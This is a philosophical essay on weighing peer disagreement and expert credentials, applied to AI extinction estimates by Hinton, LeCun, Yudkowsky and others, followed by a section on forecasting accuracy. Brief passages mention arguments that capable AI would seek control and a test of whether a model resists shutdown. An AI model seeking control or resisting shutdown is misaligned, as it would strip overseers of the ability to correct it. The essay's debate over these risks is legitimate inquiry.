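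### Kelly, Enoch and Lackey on standing firm

Kelly's 2005 paper defends what philosophers now call the right reasons view. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, and one reads it correctly while the other doesn't. When they learn that they disagree, their opposing opinions cancel out, leaving only the original evidence, which supports the person who read it correctly. She can keep her belief, and the other person should change theirs. On this view, if the arguments about AI support a risk above 50%, Hinton was wrong to move toward the people who disagreed with him.

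A person who misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who read it correctly. If one person calculates $43 from a bill and someone else who is reliable at arithmetic gets $45 from it, the first person has a reason to doubt her calculation, even if $43 is right.

Kelly also asks us to imagine that a tyrant has killed everyone who would have disagreed with us about some question. The killings don't change how good the arguments are, so Kelly thinks it would be strange if we were now entitled to more confidence. That seems right, but it doesn't show that disagreement is irrelevant. If we know that many able people would have disagreed, we should take that into account. Anyone who adjusts for other people's views on AI therefore has to allow for the sceptics who never publish a number.

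Kelly moderated his earlier view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). He now defends the total evidence view, in which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what peers make of it. If enough peers independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement can outweigh everything else. He still objects that the equal weight view makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, but two peers carelessly arrive at 70% and 90%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 80%, yet it seems odd that averaging two mistakes should make their belief reasonable. Christensen replies that they have responded correctly to the disagreement but still need to fix their earlier mistakes.

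The total evidence view probably best describes what a perfectly rational person would do, but it gives Hinton little practical help. To decide how much weight to give the original evidence, he would need to know what it supports, which is what he and his colleagues disagree about. Kelly would reply that there is no guarantee we can always tell what it's rational to believe. But the evidence about superintelligence is mostly arguments that are hard to check, so even on Kelly's later view, other people's opinions should count for a lot.

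David Enoch argues in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that people can't treat themselves as one measuring instrument among many. Hinton has to use his own judgement even to decide how reliable his colleagues are. If he thinks there are good arguments that AI systems will try to gain control, he will think a colleague who denies this has made a mistake, and mistakes are evidence of unreliability. On Enoch's view, Hinton's reason for trusting that colleague less would be the arguments, not the fact that the belief is his own.

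He is right that nobody can step outside their own judgement, but it doesn't follow that Hinton can use the judgement in dispute to assess his colleague. If he does, his colleague can do the same to him, and both will end up thinking less of each other without learning anything new about AI, as happened with the judge at the horse races.

Jennifer Lackey takes an intermediate position in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance* (2010). She argues that how far you should move depends on how much justified confidence you started with. If a colleague sincerely denies that 2 + 2 = 4, you should conclude that something is wrong with the colleague. You also know things about yourself that you don't know about them, such as that you aren't drunk, lying or distracted. If you started with little justified confidence, this private knowledge gives you little reason to favor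 your own view, and you should move a long way. Christensen can accept most of this, since knowing that you are sober doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning.

Hinton has some private knowledge of this kind. He left Google in 2023, as Harford mentions, and he knows whether he is sincere. In 2024 LeCun still worked for Meta, which was investing heavily in AI, and Hinton couldn't be sure how much that influenced LeCun. But Hinton describes estimates like his as wild guesses and gut feeling. By his own account he has little justified confidence in any particular number, so on Lackey's view he should also move a long way toward people who disagree.

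### Are Hinton and LeCun peers?

Hinton and LeCun seem to be peers by Kelly's definition. They shared the Turing Award with Bengio for their work on neural networks, and LeCun spent a year as a researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto early in his career. They have read much of the same research, and both kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them.

Elga's test is harder to pass. He describes Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even before they discuss it. She doesn't count Beth as a peer, and the equal weight view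 doesn't require her to. If she set aside every connected question to be neutral, she would have so little left to go on that, in Elga's view, there would be no fact about how reliable she thought Beth was.

Hinton and LeCun also disagree about several connected questions. Hinton thinks large language models understand what they say, while LeCun thinks they lack a basic grasp of the physical world and won't lead to human-level intelligence. Hinton expects a capable AI to seek control because control helps with almost any goal. LeCun sees the urge to dominate as a product of human evolution that engineers needn't build in. He expects them to make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft, whereas Hinton fears there won't be a second chance. Each could think the other is likely to be wrong about extinction simply because he thinks the other is wrong about these questions.

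This means the equal weight view doesn't have to recommend indecision about every controversial question, but the same reasoning lets people on either side of a deep dispute dismiss their opponents and treat only their allies as peers. Two camps could discuss AI for years, each adjusting carefully to its own members, without their views getting any closer.

Ann and Beth have almost no neutral evidence about which of them is more likely to be right. Hinton and LeCun have some, including their scientific records and smaller questions that experiments can settle, such as whether a model resists being shut down in a particular test. Records can mislead, and judging an expert by record and credentials is a problem in itself, but this evidence is enough that each man should give the other some weight. A fair-minded Hinton could think he was more likely than LeCun to be right about extinction, but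 he would struggle to defend odds of 100 to 1.

If LeCun were Hinton's only peer, giving their views equal weight would put Hinton at about 25%, halfway between his own 50% and LeCun's estimate of almost zero. Including Bengio's 20% would make the average about 23%. Hinton's adjusted estimate was lower than both averages, so he must have also listened to other people who thought the risk was small, or trusted them more than himself.

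However, Hinton doesn't seem to give everyone equal weight. In the CBS interview he said the probability of AI taking over was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that, but LeCun's figure is well under 1% and Yampolskiy's is above 99%. Deferring to other people also requires getting their views right, and *If Anyone Builds It* objects that Hinton attributed a confidence of 99.999% to Yudkowsky in the same 2024 video in which he gave his own figures.

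Another problem is that "everybody I know" isn't a random sample of informed people. If Hinton had spent those years at an institute devoted to AI risk, the same procedure might have moved him up from 50%.

### Applying equal weight to itself

Kelly, Enoch and Lackey are able philosophers who know the arguments for the equal weight view and reject it, so they seem to be Elga's peers on the subject. If they are, his view implies that he should be less confident in it.

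Applying the equal weight view to itself leads to two incompatible answers, which is worse than a loss of confidence. Suppose a follower of the view puts the risk from AI at 10% and meets a peer who puts it at 50%. Under equal weight, the follower should move to 30%. The follower then meets another peer, who thinks people should stand firm when they disagree, and must give that position a 50% chance of being correct. Divided evenly between moving to 30% and staying at 10%, the follower would presumably settle at around 20%, even though the view also requires 30%.

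Elga accepts that this problem is real in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010). He compares it to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also tells readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends another. Readers can't follow all of that advice. To be consistent, a magazine that rates other magazines can never recommend a rival over itself. Elga argues that any fundamental method of forming beliefs must likewise assume its own correctness, so he exempts the equal weight view from itself. With this exception, people should give peers equal weight on restaurant bills, horse races and AI, but not on whether to give peers equal weight.

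This looks like special pleading, since the one opinion Elga protects is his own. He replies that every rival view needs the same protection, because any rule that told people to defer to its critics would also contradict itself. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it gives no reason to prefer the equal weight view to the right reasons view, which can claim the same exemption. The objection has limited practical importance. Someone who isn't sure how far to move can move part of the way, and no one, including Hinton, needs a perfectly consistent theory to see that they shouldn't ignore their colleagues.

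### Counting the same opinion twice

Averaging estimates that people have already adjusted toward each other counts some opinions more than once, as in the earlier example of the famous thinker and four colleagues. Suppose three researchers start with independent impressions of 50%, 8% and 2%, which average 20%. The second and third admire the first, so each moves halfway toward 50%, while the first doesn't move. Their estimates are now 50%, 29% and 26%, which average 35%. The first researcher's impression makes up all of their own estimate and half of each of the others, so it gets two thirds of the weight in the average, and the other two impressions get a sixth each.

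The first researcher can make the same mistake. They might hear 29% and 26% and treat them as two separate reasons to think the risk is substantial, even though a large part of both figures comes from the researcher's own opinion.

If all three had moved to the group average instead, each would say 20%, and the average of their public figures would still be correct. But a listener could no longer see that they had disagreed, and might wrongly conclude that each had arrived at 20% independently.

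With Hinton, the error pushes the average down. Suppose his independent impression is 50% and four colleagues are at 5%. If he gives all five views equal weight, he arrives at 14%, which is inside the range he gave METR. If someone compiling expert opinion then averages Hinton's 14% with 5% for each of the four colleagues, the result is 6.8%. This counts the colleagues' doubts twice, once in Hinton's adjustment and again in the average, and cuts the weight on Hinton's own impression from a fifth to a twenty-fifth. Such an average gives people who adjust toward their colleagues less influence than people who don't.

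Anyone who wants to average experts' estimates should therefore ask each expert for both numbers, as Hinton gave them to METR, and average only the independent impressions. Preferably, the experts would give these in writing before they confer.

The all-things-considered view is better for decisions, partly because ignoring a peer makes an estimate less accurate, as the two forecasters showed. Acting on one's own impression is also dangerous when any member of a group can act alone, a problem Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five companies have each built a similar AI system, and each will release it if its own impression of the risk is below 1%. Four put the risk at 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%, and the fifth at 0.5%. The fifth company releases its system, although the average estimate is 8.7%. It would have held back if it had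 taken the others' views into account.

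## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun: judging whom to trust from credentials and record

Most people who hear that Yudkowsky puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 95%, and that LeCun puts it below 0.01%, can't check the reasoning behind those estimates the way Hinton could check his colleagues'. Averaging the two doesn't help much. The average is about 48%, and would still be about 48% if LeCun had said 1%, so the result depends almost entirely on how much weight Yudkowsky's estimate gets.

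A non-expert has to decide how far to trust each man without being able to settle the question they disagree about. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

### Deferring to someone who knows more

The philosopher John Hardwig thinks people often have to trust experts without understanding their evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he admits that he struggled with first-year calculus and may never be able to follow the evidence for relativity. He argues that his belief in relativity is still rational because he has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for it. He concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for yourself. A patient, for example, shouldn't read up a little on an illness and diagnose themselves, because their diagnosis would probably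 be worse than the doctor's.

Hardwig's argument applies only where long study of a question helps people answer it. It does in physics, where people can test theories such as relativity. Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, but nobody knows whether two decades of thinking about it brings a person closer to the right probability. LeCun's four decades of work on neural networks have taught him a great deal about how to build them, but it is much less clear whether they taught him how people would control a machine smarter than themselves.

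Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, separates two reasons for deferring to someone. A database expert has more information than you do, while an analyst expert is better at working out what information implies. If a database expert knows everything you know and more, you can adopt their probability. With an analyst expert, you should adopt the probability they would give if they had your information. For example, if a brilliant forecaster who hasn't looked outside puts the chance of rain at 20%, but you can see black clouds, you should ask what chance they would give if they knew about the clouds.

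While LeCun ran AI research at Meta, he had expert knowledge of the field because he saw work that outsiders couldn't. Yudkowsky has never worked at a large AI company, and people who defer to him do so because they think he reasons unusually well. They should therefore want to know not just his single p(doom) but what he would conclude under various assumptions, such as a treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence.

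### Should an expert's belief replace your own?

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher at the University of Oklahoma, thinks an authority's view on a question should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she explains that this applies only when you judge the authority more likely than you to be right. You still remember your own reasons and can use them on other questions.

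Her main argument, which she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if an expert is right more often than you are, then every time you overrule the expert you go back to your own, higher error rate. She compares this to experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

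Jennifer Lackey rejects this view of authority in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). She points out that you could do better than the rats by following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong, which requires you to keep considering your own evidence. Zagzebski allows people to stop trusting a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but Lackey replies that a patient can recognise this as absurd only by weighing it against what they already know. People who stop thinking about a question because an authority has answered it will also have little else to rely on if they stop trusting that authority.

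Her most relevant objection is that Zagzebski's rule fails when two authorities disagree. A listener who regarded both Yudkowsky and LeCun as authorities would have to believe both that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that it almost certainly won't. To choose between them, the listener would have to weigh evidence, which the rule was supposed to replace.

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, as jurors do when each side in a trial calls its own expert. On this view, we weigh their testimony with the other evidence, and a good adviser explains their reasons and answers questions. She adds that even when we can't tell which expert is more reliable, we can tell which one explains things better or listens more openly. These are good criteria for choosing a teacher, but an adviser who meets them can still be wrong about the probability of extinction by a factor of a hundred.

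### What a non-expert can check

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments each expert makes, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track record.

Novices usually can't judge technical arguments directly, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert keeps rebutting the other's points without being rebutted. LeCun claims that AI needn't want to dominate anyone. Yudkowsky answers, as Hinton does, that control helps with almost any goal. LeCun replies that engineers can give AI explicit objectives and guardrails that it must satisfy before acting. Yudkowsky seems to have the better of this exchange, since nobody has shown that such guardrails would hold in a system smarter than its designers. But Goldman warns that quick, polished answers can come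 from practice, and Yudkowsky has been giving these answers for more than twenty years.

Counting supporters is useful only if they would have noticed a mistake. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Suppose the guru's opinion doubles the odds that a claim is true. If a follower has an 80% chance of agreeing whether the guru is right or wrong, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8 = 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If a more critical reader would agree 80% of the time when the guru is right and 40% when he is wrong, that reader's agreement has a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and doubles the odds again.

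Many people who expect AI to kill everyone got the idea from Yudkowsky, so their agreement adds little. Paul Christiano's agreement counts for more because he has debated Yudkowsky at length. In June 2022 he published a list of the points on which they agree and disagree. He accepts that AI takeover is a serious danger but puts its probability at 22%. LeCun's most useful supporter may be Gary Marcus, who has argued with him for years about neural networks but also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

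LeCun has much stronger credentials than Yudkowsky. He has a Turing Award and a professorship at New York University, while Yudkowsky has no degree and didn't attend high school. But Hinton and Bengio shared that Turing Award, and their estimates of 10–20% are at least a thousand times LeCun's 0.01%. So credentials are a reason to take LeCun more seriously than Yudkowsky, but they give little support to an estimate as low as his.

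Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. LeCun worked for Meta for over a decade and then started a company to develop an alternative to large language models, so he gains if people think AI is safe and today's leading approach is a dead end. Yudkowsky's institute depends on donors who fear AI, and he has staked his reputation on the danger. These interests could affect either man's judgement even if he is sincere, and it's hard to say whose they affect more.

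Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because predictions that only experts can assess when they are made often become easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 it took an astronomer to know that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction after it came true, but Yudkowsky and LeCun have both made many other predictions about AI.

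### Yudkowsky's past predictions

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay in which he treated extinction by AI as virtually certain and suggested that humanity try to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought newcomers to the field were frightened because of who had written the essay, since it contained few new arguments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) gives six examples from Yudkowsky's past to show why people should be wary of deferring to him. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously, and put existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

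Two of Yudkowsky's early predictions clearly failed. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive "no later than 2010" and to destroy humanity by default. He hoped to prevent this by building superintelligence first, which was a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began designing a programming language for the job, Flare, and said it would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

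Garfinkel's next example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement who have a deep insight and, with little computing power, write an AI that improves its own code and soon transforms the world. Hanson emphasized computing power and data more, and AI progress since then has needed enormous amounts of both. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky thought the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in the passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson also got things wrong. For example, he praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense, which now looks like a dead end.

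Two more examples concern arguments. Garfinkel says that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the risk at around 50%, although his case still had important gaps and relied heavily on AI improving very suddenly. In 2016 Yudkowsky also gave prominence to "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the theorem implies little or nothing about real systems. These examples are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability, because a reader can count them against him only after deciding that his arguments for AI risk were poor, and Christensen's independence rule forbids that. Garfinkel later wrote that he might drop the coherence example.

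Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of this record. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel thought the disavowal was mostly about why Yudkowsky had been slow to see that AI itself was dangerous and didn't address why his forecasts had been so confident.

Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

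### What his defenders said

Some readers objected that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made his worst predictions, and that anyone would look foolish if judged by their school essays. Garfinkel replied that very few young people decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then start an organisation to stop it. The nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. Both points are fair, but a prediction from 1999 should count for less than one from 2019, because people can learn a lot in twenty years.

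The charge of cherry-picking is harder to answer, and Garfinkel didn't try to. He called his examples cherry-picked from the start and later explained that he had written down the first ones that came to mind. A list of failed predictions can't show how often someone is right. Almost anyone who had published bold predictions for twenty years would have enough failures to fill an essay, so such a list is only slight evidence that Yudkowsky is less reliable than other bold thinkers.

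Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that people who do original work will have mixed records, and that researchers with no embarrassing predictions have mostly avoided making big claims. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take AI risk seriously, and much of the field has since moved toward his views. Ngo also suspected that Yudkowsky reports what he believes before adjusting for other people's opinions, while most people report what they believe after adjusting. If so, comparing his estimates with theirs makes him look worse than he is.

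Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but thought this didn't settle whether his probabilities are accurate. The first person to take seriously the idea that COVID leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are overconfident. So Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but a much weaker reason to adopt his 95% estimate. Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to adopt it and has often warned against deference. The quality of his arguments also doesn't depend on who wrote them.

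Ngo and Shah then argued about how much Yudkowsky's number matters. Ngo suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% sure. If Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight, he gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. The research then looks about twice as valuable to him, which would seldom decide whether to fund it.

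Shah replied that taking Yudkowsky's numbers literally can change decisions far more than that. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a lasting difference. If AI's chance of killing everyone is 50%, that rises to 1 in 2. A funder who moved from 50% to 99.99% would therefore value pandemic prevention 5,000 times less. Anyone who wants to defer to Yudkowsky should make Ngo's correction first.

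Garfinkel later admitted that he hadn't supported his main conclusion well enough, because he never explained how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his experience and originality. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. The two failed forecasts support that view, though they are weaker evidence of how overconfident Yudkowsky is now.

### LeCun's past predictions

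LeCun's record includes at least one excellent prediction. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning without human-provided labels as the cake and other kinds of learning as only the icing and the cherry. Large language models get most of their knowledge this way, by being trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

LeCun's predictions about what language models would be unable to do have held up poorly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table. He thought no text explained this, so a model that learned only from text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer such questions. LeCun could say that answering correctly isn't the same as understanding, but he had predicted what models would learn, and people can only test that by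 looking at the models' answers.

In March 2023, at a debate at New York University, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct only 0.7% of the time. LeCun said this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

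The formula assumes that models can't recover from their mistakes, but a model can notice an error and go back. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top mathematics contest for school students. It worked under the same rules as the contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Its answers were proofs several pages long, and LeCun's argument predicted the most trouble with long answers. The system was still a language model, though his defenders could call the training that made this possible a major redesign.

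Like Garfinkel's examples, these are not a fair sample, but they all point the same way and are much more recent than Yudkowsky's worst misses. They should make a listener doubt LeCun when he says that dangerous AI is a long way off.

LeCun's estimate of extinction also depends on his belief that engineers will be able to control AI when it arrives, and the failed predictions don't test that belief. A listener who trusted LeCun, and so gave dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving this century and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it arrived, would have put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. If the failed predictions led that listener to raise the chance of arrival to 80%, the risk would rise eightfold, to 0.8%. To get near Yudkowsky's figure, the listener would also have to stop trusting LeCun about control.

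### The Olympiad forecasts

The same Olympiad result settled one of Yudkowsky's few precise public disagreements with another AI researcher. In November 2021 he and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano had revised his guess after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, and Yudkowsky had spent less time on his.

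In the summer of 2025, it still wasn't obvious whether an AI would reach the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, but Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted shortly before the 2025 contest that no AI had yet reached gold. After OpenAI's gold-level result, Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

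Both men had thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, but Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the win favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. Christiano had agreed in advance to call this one bit of "epistemic credit". If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

Christiano first suggested that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. We can apply this to their views on extinction if we treat Yudkowsky's 95% and Christiano's 20% for most people dying as answers to the same question. The average would then rise from 57.5% to 70% because of the result of a mathematics contest for teenagers.

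One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable, which raises the average by less than one point. Christiano largely agreed, moved his suggestion to a footnote, and said it would be fine not to update much either way. He described his forecast as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. He had looked for a disagreement with Yudkowsky that would test those more directly, but they hadn't been able to find one.

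A commenter on Christiano's post did better than Yudkowsky, with an estimate of 30% described as "just an intuition". That estimate beat Yudkowsky's by a factor of 1.9, almost as much as his beat Christiano's, yet nobody proposes doubling the weight given to the commenter's views on extinction. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, the result is better evidence of Christiano's caution than of any special insight by Yudkowsky.

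The result should probably affect a listener's view of AI more than their view of either forecaster. Christiano had said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky has long argued that takeoff would be fast, so someone who followed Christiano's reasoning would move closer to Yudkowsky's view without trusting him more.

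### Which experts count

Choosing between LeCun and Yudkowsky on credentials and record requires knowing which field's expertise is relevant. If it's machine learning, LeCun is far ahead. Machine learning researchers know how to train AI systems and can often say which methods work. But even those with similar training and achievements disagree enormously about the risk of extinction, which suggests that knowing how to build neural networks isn't enough to estimate it.

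Alignment researchers study the question most directly, but many were worried before they entered the field, which makes their high estimates weaker evidence. Goldman considers a whole field's bias harder for an outsider to detect than one person's financial interest, because the other experts the outsider might consult share that bias.

The best forecasters have shown that they can put accurate probabilities on many kinds of events, which makes them analyst experts in Hall's sense, but those events mostly resolve within a few years and resemble past events. Historians of technology know of many inventions that people wrongly expected to be catastrophic, and of some dangers that people ignored for too long. None of those inventions could pursue its own goals, so it's hard to know how relevant they are to AI.

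Goldman also distinguishes experts who know the answers to a field's main questions from those who know only the relevant evidence and arguments. Nobody can yet show that they are the first kind of expert on extinction by AI, but LeCun and Yudkowsky are both the second kind, on different parts of the subject. A listener can reasonably trust LeCun's account of how engineers train a neural network, and Yudkowsky's account of what might go wrong if a very capable network had the wrong goals. But neither man's record comes close to justifying the confidence of his estimate.

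## Forecasting tournaments on world politics: one forecaster against the average of many

The evidence on how well Yudkowsky and LeCun forecast is a handful of predictions that other people chose because they were memorable. There is much better evidence on forecasters of elections, wars and prices, because researchers asked many of them the same questions and waited to see what happened. On those questions, the average of many forecasts has usually been more accurate than a single expert's forecast. But a small minority of forecasters have done well year after year, and their forecasts deserve more weight than the rest.

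### Galton's ox

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He reported that the middle guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed weight was 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found that the middle guess was 1,208 lb and the dressed weight was 1,197 lb, which was also the mean of all the guesses.

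Single guesses were much worse. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically were from the mean, was about 62 lb. One competitor guessed 1,197 lb and did as well as the crowd, but nobody could have known beforehand which card to trust.

Galton thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and that estimating the meat on a live animal was part of their job. If so, the contest is evidence for averaging the guesses of informed people. It is also a single case, and an error of zero must have been partly luck.

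### Why averages win

Averages do well because people's errors partly cancel out. An identity shows by how much:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the mean squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 away from the average of 0.7, so the spread is 0.01. The average forecast's squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, which equals the mean squared error of the two forecasts minus the spread (0.10 − 0.01).

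This works because each person's error is the average's error plus that person's distance from the average. The distances above and below the average sum to zero, so the mean of the squared errors equals the average's squared error plus the spread. With the ox, the average's error was zero, so the individuals' mean squared error equaled the spread.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every question. The average forecast always scores at least as well as a randomly picked member would on average, and better if the members disagree at all. But it can score worse than the best member. In the example, the person who said 0.8 scored 0.04, which is better than the average forecast's 0.09.

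A large gain from averaging also doesn't mean that the average is informative. Yudkowsky's 95% and LeCun's near-zero average about 47.5%. If AI kills everyone, the two men's Brier scores would average 0.50, and the score for 47.5% would be 0.28. If it doesn't, the figures would be 0.45 and 0.23. Averaging seems to cut the error almost in half in both cases, but someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would score 0.25 in either.

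### Tetlock's experts

For the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts forecast political and economic events for almost twenty years. On each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361 forecasts, probably because that figure counts the three outcomes separately.

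Dan Gardner, a writer, and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did far better. The best type explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters could barely predict 20%, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says commentators rarely mention. Gardner and Tetlock think more knowledge stops improving political forecasts once a forecaster knows about as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

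Much of the experts' error came from overconfidence. Tetlock said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events experts gave a 90% probability happened only about 70% of the time. Someone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time. Saying 70% would have earned a better score of 0.21, so the experts' overconfidence cancelled out the value of what they knew.

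Tetlock found that accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on their politics or qualifications. He borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes" draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes forecast better than random guessing, and hedgehogs forecast worse. Hedgehogs were even less accurate in their own fields than outside them. People can call almost anyone they disagree with a hedgehog, including Yudkowsky and LeCun, who have each defended one central view of AI for years.

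### Do famous experts do worse?

Tetlock's study is often cited as proof that famous experts are worse forecasters. The critic Louis Menand wrote that an expert's accuracy falls with greater "self-confidence, renown, and, beyond a certain point, depth of knowledge". The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* repeats this line.

The evidence that famous experts forecast less accurately is weak. Overcoming Bias describes a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy, and lists it among the background factors that were not statistically significant. Tetlock also found that experts who argued "on the one hand" and "on the other" got less public attention, with a correlation of 0.28, so their style of argument explains only about 8% of the variation in attention (0.28 squared). He thinks the influence runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and also more likely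 to seek publicity.

A listener should therefore suspect that a famous thinker's estimate is somewhat overconfident, but shouldn't ignore it. For AI catastrophe, that suspicion applies equally to a figure below 0.01% and one above 95%.

Tetlock's experts worked alone and anonymously, with no prize to compete for. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the study measured how experts usually perform, and that the experts might have done better with more incentive.

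### Two hundred studies of combined forecasts

By the time Tetlock published his book, researchers had decades of evidence in favour of averaging. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works on subjects including inflation, rainfall, football results and sunspots. Clemen called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy. In one large competition, researchers used many statistical methods to forecast 1,001 economic series, then combined the forecasts in two ways. Both combinations did well, and the simple average did better than the more complicated scheme.

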